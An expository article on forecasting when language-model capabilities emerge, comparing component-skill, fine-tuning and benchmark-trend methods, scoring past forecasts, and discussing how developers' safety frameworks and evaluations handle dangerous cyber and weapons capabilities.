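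Whether a backtest succeeds can depend on including a single model past the threshold. Suppose two models get 2 and 5 answers right on a test of 100 questions where guessing almost never works. The gap could easily be luck, so many different slopes would fit. A third model scoring 30% would determine the curve fairly well, but by then the jump has begun.

Wu and Lo looked for information in the flat part of the curve. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and ranked the questions by difficulty, based on how well models below the emergence threshold did on them. To measure small changes, they used the probability a model gave to the right answer as a share of the total it gave to the available options. As models grew, they got worse at the hard questions before they got better. On the easy questions they improved, got worse, and then improved again. These opposite trends roughly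 cancelled out, which kept the average flat until the second improvement on the easy questions began, close to the point of emergence.

One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", which is less than the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that knows the physics but overlooks the negation is missing one component skill. The product rule doesn't cover the possibility that such a model can do worse on a multiple-choice test than a model that knows nothing.

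To turn the pattern into a forecast, Wu and Lo developed a method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the questions into three groups by difficulty, then fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the threshold. They extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise and an ordinary sigmoid did not. On an arithmetic test, the sigmoid's forecast was reasonable, but only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the acceleration.

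Still, no one could have made this forecast at the time, because without the stronger models' scores they would not have known that a rise was about to begin. Wu and Lo used those scores to locate the threshold by eye, and cut the data there. They also chose the curve shapes after seeing the pattern. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which is flexible enough to follow two turns but can rise or fall steeply beyond the data. On MMLU the forecast was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones, so part of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled.

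It's also unclear what "easy" means here. One of the easiest questions asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The answer is 90%, which was option A. Small models may have favoured it because of its position or because the number sounded plausible. If so, some of the opposite movement would come from changes in how models guess. Wu and Lo doubt that every jump follows this pattern. To use the method on questions with free-form answers, a forecaster would first have to find a suitable continuous score.

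### Counting very rare successes

When a computer can check the answers, forecasters can have a weak model try the same problem thousands of times and count its rare successes. Hu and others introduced this method, called PassUntil, in 2023. Wu and Lo note that it shows gradual improvement with scale. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to predict how well it would write code, and they were off by 0.05%.

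OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its technical report from 2023, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It registered the predictions before training finished. The forecast assumed that

$$-\,\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = a\,C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $a$ and $k$ are positive constants. Suppose that the left side is 3.0 for a small model and falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then goes from 5% to 9%, 15% and 22% as compute grows a thousandfold.

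OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was accurate for the group of 23 problems whose results OpenAI published in detail. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI's forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, far more than the factor of four that Snell and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning. But OpenAI could use only problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many attempts. It was forecasting how often a larger model would succeed at tasks the smaller ones could already do occasionally. If no model succeeds in any affordable number of attempts, there is no trend to extend. Attempts at long agent tasks are also expensive, so few forecasters could run one thousands of times. On multiple-choice tests with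 four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so occasional successes are not evidence of ability.

OpenAI's formula also limits what multiplicative emergence can explain. Suppose a task needs several skills and the pass rate on each follows the formula. Under the product rule, the negative logarithms of the pass rates add up. If $k$ is the same for every skill, the composite task follows the same formula with a larger $a$. If $k$ differs, the slowest-improving skill matters more as models grow, and the composite task improves less than its early trend would suggest. In either case, the composite task never improves more than that trend suggests. Hu and colleagues found tasks that improved faster than this kind of trend predicts. Multiplying steadily improving skills cannot explain those cases, so at least one of the skills would have to speed up itself.

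### Tasks without a usable trend

Many tasks do not follow a simple trend. Lourie and colleagues found a close linear fit on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). The other 28 are not all unpredictable, since some stayed low and then rose along an S-shaped curve, the shape that Ruan and colleagues fit. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The 39% also describes only how often a line closely fits existing scores, which doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

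Small changes to a test can change the type of trend. On CommonsenseQA, one set of models improved steadily, while another set's scores moved first one way and then the other. The two research groups had trained their models on some of the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend checking for a trend in one's own setting before relying on it. A forecaster who combines published scores from several sources would have to make sure everyone ran the test the same way.

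A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and others explains part of the irregularity. A model's probability for the right answer often improves smoothly with scale, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong option 0.15, with the rest going to other text, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer has improved. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how probability moves between specific wrong answers, and these movements are much less regular. In the question about heat, for example, models that have learned some physics tend to favor one wrong option.

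This explanation concerns multiple-choice tests and does not apply in the same way to tests where agents have to write working software. Forecasters have cared most about these agent tests since 2025.

### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how good the best agent would be at a given date. Earlier methods such as Sloth often predict an average model's performance, and they may need training details that frontier developers keep secret.

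Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods of predicting benchmark scores on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods predict a score directly, as a sigmoid of either training compute or release date. The other four first predict a model's general ability from compute or release date with a straight line, then convert it into a score with a sigmoid. The measure of ability is either the first component of Ruan and colleagues or the model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date and then the score from Elo rating, which did well in the backtest and needs only public information.

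In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used it to forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-problem version of SWE-bench. Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts. For the first two, they made separate forecasts for agents with simple supporting software and for the best publicly reported agents. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were 54% and 87%, respectively.

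Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports the actual results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, along with the median answers of 421 participants in a forecasting survey. The table uses the forecasts for the best reported agents, except on RE-Bench, where only a forecast for simple agents exists.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
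|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 percentage points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, models improved more than four times as much as predicted. This error may be partly due to comparing a forecast for simple agents with the best reported result, which covers only five of the seven problems. On software and hacking, the trend forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's, but they were much less accurate on machine-learning research.

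Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted nearly all of them to models that improved through pretraining, before developers began to use much more compute for reasoning and reinforcement learning. Two of the three results fit this warning, but on SWE-bench Verified most forecasters predicted scores that were too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

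Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would pass a high threshold.

| Threshold | Central forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 100% on most of the tasks in February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 by the end of 2025 |

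The trend's predicted date for reaching the threshold on SWE-bench Verified was off by only about a month, because a slow year and a sudden gain happened to offset each other. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026 and Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.9% in April. The best agents went from about 2.5 successes per failure to 4.2 during 2025, and then to 15 within a few months.

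On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed the threshold two months before the interval began. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved all 35. If it had failed the other five, its score on all 40 tasks would have been 87.5%. On RE-Bench, the result fell inside the interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide.

The forecasts for agents with simple software are hard to score because the record results come from agents that developers tuned. Differences in setup can have a large effect on scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores for the same models improved significantly in February 2026 after a major upgrade of the supporting software, the test environments and the limits on text length.

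None of the three benchmarks tests whether a trend can predict a capability jump, since the best models were already well above zero on all of them. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, comes closer. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 24%. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the survey's reference scores were updated to include o3 soon after it opened, so many respondents probably knew about the jump. Their accuracy is therefore better evidence that people can forecast progress after a jump than that they can predict the jump itself.

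### The arrival of reasoning models

o3 was one of the first reasoning models, and a trend fitted to earlier models can predict their scores only if the new training method doesn't change the pace of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capabilities. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well it predicted later models' results, and then repeated this with a later date. The first measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The others were METR's time horizon and two indices built from mathematics problems and from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

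Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or has kept speeding up.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on this kind of task. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that models may not have made the same gain on tasks without such checks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace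 hard to detect.

By Epoch AI's latest figures, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the pace at about 8 points a year until April 2024. In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score, 130 points. Extending the old pace from there gives a forecast of about 146 points for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, 16 points above the forecast, which is about two years of progress at the old pace.

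Nobody could have fitted the second line in advance, because fitting it requires scores from several reasoning models. The date of the break is uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places it in April 2024 for the index and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. If the April date is right, something other than reasoning models had already increased the pace, such as greater use of reinforcement learning.

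The trend may have bent again in 2026. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes results from Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, which rises by 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months ahead of the trend. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the line, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show that the trend had returned to its old course. According to the notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic estimated that its trend had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, and attributed this to human researchers. The range is wide because few models came after the bend.

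In October 2026, METR explained the cause differently. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. METR considers a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. A capability that the older trend put one year away would arrive in about six months at twice the pace, and in eight or nine months at 1.4 times the pace.

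## What component skills add to a forecast

Component skills might give a forecaster an earlier signal than fine-tuning or a fitted trend, since models usually have some success at the parts of a task before they can do the whole. No published study seems to have tested this by forecasting the same task in all three ways. Two studies come close, but neither uses component skills in the strict sense.

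### Predicting tool use from other tests

Tool use means calling outside programs, such as a search engine, and working with what they return. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried to predict this skill from tests where models improve earlier in training. They started with 42 benchmarks and used two measures to choose among them.

*Alignment* is the correlation between a benchmark's scores and scores on T-Eval, a test of tool use, across 34 released models. Mathematics, programming and general reasoning benchmarks had the highest alignment. But scores on several of these are unstable early in training, so Zhang and colleagues chose six well-aligned multiple-choice tests with steadier early scores. Most are Chinese tests of reading comprehension or of whether one sentence follows from another.

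*Consistency* compares how much small models' scores vary when the models are trained on different data with how much they vary when the models are trained on different random shuffles of the same data. The first variation was 57 times the second on one of the reading tests, but on one of the inference tests, changing the data made no more difference than reshuffling it. The forecast is a weighted sum of the early scores, with more weight on tests that do well on both measures.

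Zhang and colleagues then trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens each. For each size they used six recipes, combining three ways of filtering the text with two learning-rate schedules. The models could hardly use tools until the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of tool calls. The researchers wanted to predict how the six versions of each size would rank after fine-tuning on T-Eval and on CIBench, another test of tool use. Six versions make 15 pairs, and the table shows how many each method put in the wrong order.

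| Basis of the forecast | 1.8 billion, T-Eval | 1.8 billion, CIBench | 7 billion, T-Eval | 7 billion, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests, after 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Six tests, after 3.6 trillion tokens | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on held-out text | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The early forecast for the larger models was more accurate than its three errors suggest, because all three were ties. The two learning-rate schedules had not yet diverged after 0.5 trillion tokens, so three pairs had identical scores. The six tests ordered the other 12 pairs correctly with 86% of the training still to come.

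The weighted score from the six tests is much weaker at forecasting a jump than at ranking models of the same size. On T-Eval, which measures tool use, the small models scored between 22 and 24 and the large ones between 56 and 60. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models within each size and did not try to predict this difference. The weighted score would not have predicted it, because it rose by less than five points from the small models to the large ones. Extending the relation between the weighted score and T-Eval among the small models gives the large ones a T-Eval score below 30.

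Zhang and colleagues chose the six tests because their scores correlate with tool-use scores, but the tests are not components of tool use. They also add the test scores, whereas the product rule would multiply them. To calculate the correlations, they needed tool-use scores from 34 models, and a forecaster would not have such scores for a capability that no model has yet. The scaling-law forecasts did worse than guessing, so outperforming them doesn't show that the six tests would outperform the observational method of Ruan and colleagues.

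In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the principal component taken from benchmark scores is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns instead estimates several capabilities that depend on size and determine scores, apart from measurement error. On subtasks left out of the fitting, this approach had a prediction error about a fifth lower than observational scaling laws did. Separating abilities can therefore improve a prediction, but Kearns predicted scores on new tasks, not the arrival of an ability in stronger models. The capabilities are also statistical factors, so they can't be tested individually.

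### An illustrative example with ten skills

The example below uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose a task needs ten component skills, all with the same success rate, and the product rule holds. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of success on each skill.

| Model | Relative compute | Success on each skill | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
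| Existing | 10 | 25% | about 1 in a million |
| Existing | 100 | 50% | about 1 in a thousand |
| Planned | 1,000 | 75% | 5.6% |
| Planned | 10,000 | 90% | 35% |

The strongest existing model has only an 18% chance of solving at least one task on a benchmark of 200 whole tasks. The forecaster would most likely see all three models score zero, which is consistent with any date for the jump. With 200 tests of each skill, the forecaster would see success rates near 10%, 25% and 50%, accurate to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to extend the trend and predict that the composite score will rise above zero with the next tenfold increase. PassUntil, which counts rare successes on the whole task, would need millions of attempts with the middle model to get a second point on the curve.

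The same multiplication makes component tests efficient for showing that a model can't yet do something. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start an agent at each milestone of a longer task. If the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, the evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the product of the four success rates is at most about 0.006%. If the agent had instead failed 40 attempts at the whole task, the evaluator could only conclude that its success rate is below about 9%.

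This advantage disappears if the successes share a cause. Suppose the agent passes every milestone on some runs and none on the others. It then completes the whole task as often as it passes each milestone, and 40 failed milestone tests give the same 9% limit as 40 failed attempts at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and others, which found that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes a task.

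Forecasters can also get a signal from a failing model without listing its skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* does this with expert-written solutions. The model reads a solution once, and at each token the researchers record measures such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. On 18 reasoning models, a combination of such measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with test scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. Within training runs, using the measures to extrapolate accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute gave about half the error of other methods. To convert the measures into a success rate, however, a forecaster has to know what accuracy corresponds to a given measurement, and can't learn that from three models that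 all score zero.

### How errors multiply

In the example, the planned model's 90% on each skill is a forecast. If it could be off by 3 percentage points, the composite score could be anywhere from $0.87^{10}$, or 25%, to $0.93^{10}$, or 48%. For $n$ skills with success rate $p$ and a small error $\Delta p$ in each, the relative error in the composite rate $P$ is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx n\,\frac{\Delta p}{p} \quad \text{(shared errors)}, \qquad \frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\Delta p}{p} \quad \text{(independent errors)}.$$

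If the errors were independent, some of the ten forecasts would be too high and others too low, so the composite score would typically fall between 31% and 39%. The wider range is the safer assumption, because a single cause, such as better training data, can affect all ten skills at once.

The error matters less when forecasting when the ability will arrive. If each skill reaches only 87% at the planned scale, the developer needs about 1.9 times the planned compute to bring the composite score to 35%. If each reaches 93%, the developer needs less than half the planned compute. The forecast is therefore off by about a factor of two in compute, which is comparable to the 2.6-fold error in model size that Snell and colleagues would have counted as a success. The composite score rises so steeply that even a modest error in timing greatly changes the score expected on a given date.

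### Missing skills and the cost of combining

A wrong list of skills can distort a forecast more than errors in measuring them. Suppose the task needs an eleventh skill that the forecaster overlooked, and the model gets it right 20% of the time. The composite score is then 7% instead of 35%. If the model lacks the skill entirely, the score is zero, and it will jump if the model suddenly learns the skill. Multiplicative emergence is supposed to explain this kind of jump, but a forecaster with an incomplete list would expect the rise too early and have no warning of the real one.

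Including a skill that the task doesn't need makes the forecast too low. If the model succeeds at that skill 20% of the time, the forecast would be 7% when the true rate is 35%. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, and underestimates are likely with agents because they can often work around a weakness.

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs to process scientific images, tested separately whether Claude Opus 4.6 could plan each solution and whether it could write the individual parts of the program. The published success rates imply that the model completed the following numbers of tasks.

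| | Program parts correct | Program parts incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan correct | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| Plan incorrect | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

The plan was correct on 51% of the tasks and the program parts on 23%, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 12%, but the actual rate was 30%. Of the 17 successes, 12 came on tasks where the model had failed at least one component test, partly because the full agent could reflect on its work and correct it. The model also failed two of the seven tasks on which it had passed both component tests. Combining the parts may add difficulty of its own, though seven tasks are too few to measure how much.

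In the ten-skill example, if each of the nine links between successive skills works 95% of the time, the composite score falls from 35% to 22%. The forecaster can look for weak links while the composite score is still zero by testing the skills in pairs. Two skills at 50% should succeed together 25% of the time. If they succeed together only 20% of the time, the link between them works 80% of the time, and nine such links would reduce the composite score to 13% of the product of the individual skill scores. Even that estimate may be too high, because GPT-4's success rate per skill in Skill-Mix fell as the list of skills grew, so links in a long combination may be weaker than links in a pair.

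The product rule can also be wrong when pass rates are averaged over different tasks. On *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents must build on their own earlier code, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 57% of individual steps and solves 18.5% of whole tasks. At that step rate, the product rule gives 18% for three steps but only 0.4% for ten, so its estimate would be far too low if the tasks are much longer than three steps.

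Successes on this benchmark cluster on certain tasks. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 would solve 56% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It actually solves 32%, and 38 of the 69 tasks are unsolved by any model. A forecaster should therefore multiply success rates within groups of similar tasks, because the average rate describes neither the easy tasks nor the nearly impossible ones.

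### When the components are known

Researchers know the components behind a model's ability to continue a repeated pattern, and have used one of them to predict when the ability appears. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compared when the previous-token head formed with when the ability appeared in five Pythia models. The ability appeared about 1.24 times as far into training as the head, close to the ratio of 1.19 that Howe found in much smaller networks. Dong then fixed the ratio and used it to predict when the ability would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. The choice of component mattered in a separate comparison, where predictions from the previous-token head were off by 8.7% and those from randomly chosen heads by 42.5%.

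The six successes are somewhat less impressive because the Pythia models differ so little in timing that predicting the same timing for all of them might have worked nearly as well.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from theory. In its model of softmax attention, which most language models use, copying begins abruptly with no precursor signal, so nobody could predict it from anything observable. Dong's measurements support part of this, since the ability's own score was flat beforehand. But the useful warning came from a different head, and someone watching only the composite ability would have missed it.

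To find the parts of a capability, Dong removes attention heads one at a time just after the capability appears. Across seven capabilities in Pythia models, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the capability. If the remaining parts had still earned partial credit, 50% to 83% should have survived. Removing a random head made no difference. These results fit the idea that a composite capability needs all its parts. But this procedure, like the correlations that Zhang and colleagues used, works only after some model has acquired the capability. For a capability that no model has, researchers still have to guess which skills it needs.

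### Comparing the three methods

| | Component skills | Fine-tuning weaker models | Trends in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster must have | A complete list of skills, a test for each, and an estimate of how well they combine | Checkpoints, their pretraining loss, and examples with the same structure as the task | Comparable scores from many models |
| Works while every model is at chance | Yes, if models have some success on the components | Yes, if fine-tuning lifts some checkpoints above chance | Usually not |
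| Lead shown so far | About 15% of a training run, for one ability in small networks | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, on four tests | 11 months for agents and a thousandfold in compute for GPT-4's coding, both from scores above zero |
| Form of the answer | A success rate at a given scale | The pretraining loss at which the score leaves chance | A score at a given date or scale |
| Main way it fails | The list is wrong, or combining the skills is harder than assumed | The forecast shifts with the choice of checkpoints and examples | The trend bends, or no simple trend exists |

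The leads in the table are in different units, but most can be converted to compute. Howe's ratio is equivalent to a lead of about 1.2-fold, compared with roughly fourfold for the best fine-tuning forecast. Kearns shows that training compute for influential language models grew tenfold every 1.2 years from 2017 to 2025. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about nine months.

By the rule of Arora and Goyal, the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase then makes the combinations larger by a factor of

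$$2^{\log 4/\log 100} \approx 1.23.$$

A model that could handle sets of five skills would move up to sets of six. If a tenfold increase in compute alone were enough for a doubling, the factor would be about 1.5, and the sets would grow to seven or eight. Both figures are lower bounds.

In the ten-skill example, a fourfold increase in compute raises the success rate on each skill from 50% to 66% and the composite score from 0.1% to 1.6%. A fine-tuning forecast that looks a fourfold increase ahead could show that the score was about to rise from near zero. The model would still need a further 25-fold increase in compute to succeed about a third of the time, and only the component forecast can estimate that later stage.

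Fine-tuning can also be used to check the list of skills. Suppose the component forecast predicts that the score will rise above zero after a fourfold increase in compute, but the emergence law predicts that this will take a much larger increase. Either the fine-tuning examples were poor, the list lacks a skill, or the skills are harder to combine than the forecaster assumed. The forecaster can investigate all three possibilities before anyone trains the larger model.

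## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities in practice

A harmful project usually takes several abilities, most of which are harmless or useful on their own. Breaking into a company's computers, for example, requires reading code, understanding networks, spotting a flaw and keeping a long plan on track. Suppose a model gets each of the first three right 95% of the time but manages the planning only 5% of the time. By the product rule, it succeeds at the whole project about 4% of the time. Improving planning to 50% would raise that to 43%, whereas perfecting the other three skills would raise it only to 5%. A developer who tracked only the skills that sound dangerous could overlook planning and miss this tenfold increase in the success rate.

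The improvement doesn't have to come from a larger model, since written reasoning or a tool can make up for a weak skill. A person and a model can also each supply skills that the other lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned a trial of this from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with access to AI tools. Such a trial measures what a person and a model can do together, which separate tests of either would miss.

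### Thresholds for whole tasks

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that researchers can't reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. They add that it is still unclear whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

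In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

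A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Both conditions describe whole tasks, without setting a level for any component skill.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply this threshold to Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had. Neither announcement mentions a forecast. The first warning came 25 days before the final judgement, when the model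 already existed.

The evidence included tests of part of the hacking process and of the whole process. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that covers only developing attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it had to find the flaws itself and combine them.

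The security company Irregular was less sure about the hardest targets. With OpenAI's cooperation, it tested the model on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult group. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right if the two companies mean different things by "hardened", but a forecaster would have needed to know which meaning counted.

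Anthropic's thresholds also describe whole projects. One threshold in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong overall case for safety.

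One of Anthropic's thresholds, on the automation of AI research, does allow for forecasts. A model can reach it if Anthropic observes "or expects" AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of that automation. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The range METR considers plausible for Anthropic's recent speedup includes values below and above double, so a threshold at exactly double is hard to apply even after the event.

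### Margins and testing intervals

Developers need a safety margin if a dangerous capability can appear between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined this margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that a model would fail them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It planned to repeat the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model could then exceed the test threshold by a factor of four before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

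In the ten-skill example, a fourfold increase in compute raises the success rate on the whole task from 5.6% to 20%, and a sixfold increase raises it to 27%. If 27% is the dangerous level, a margin that covers a sixfold increase requires an alarm at 5.6%. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 50 attempts to have a 94% chance of seeing at least one success. Ten attempts would more often than not produce none, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model was far from the threshold.

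Version 3.0 of the policy also commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If training compute grows tenfold every 1.2 years, as Kearns found for influential models up to 2025, it increases by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six. Both increases are smaller than the old fourfold interval. But this calculation leaves out improvements from reinforcement learning and better tools.

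In August, OpenAI applied another kind of margin by tightening security when it could no longer show that Astra was below the Critical level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. Several companies took a similar approach to biological weapons risks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that they released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking to build such weapons. This standard provides protection when test results are uncertain, but it gives no warning about a model that nobody has trained yet.

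### Scoring an attack step by step

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of AISI test, which make it possible to compare progress on parts of a cyberattack with progress on a whole one. The first consists of separate challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The second, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

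Models completed more and more steps of the attack long before any model finished it. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If that trend had continued in a straight line, the average run would have reached the last step about four years later. In April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. The larger budget explains part of the difference, since it raised the average for Opus 4.6 to 16 steps.

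At the larger budget, the average rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, and the number of complete attacks rose from none to three. The product rule predicts a similar pattern. If every step were equally hard and a failed step ended the run, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and one averaging 22 steps would finish about 46%. The actual figures were 0% and 30%. The shortfall could arise because runs tend to stop at the same few difficult steps, but with only ten runs per model it could also be luck.

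A step count can also hide what a model can do later in the attack. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second exercise, which involves industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections. The result therefore didn't show whether it had the specialised skills to attack the equipment. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed this exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed six attacks on The Last Ones, up from three. A test of one checkpoint is thus a poor guide even to the finished model.

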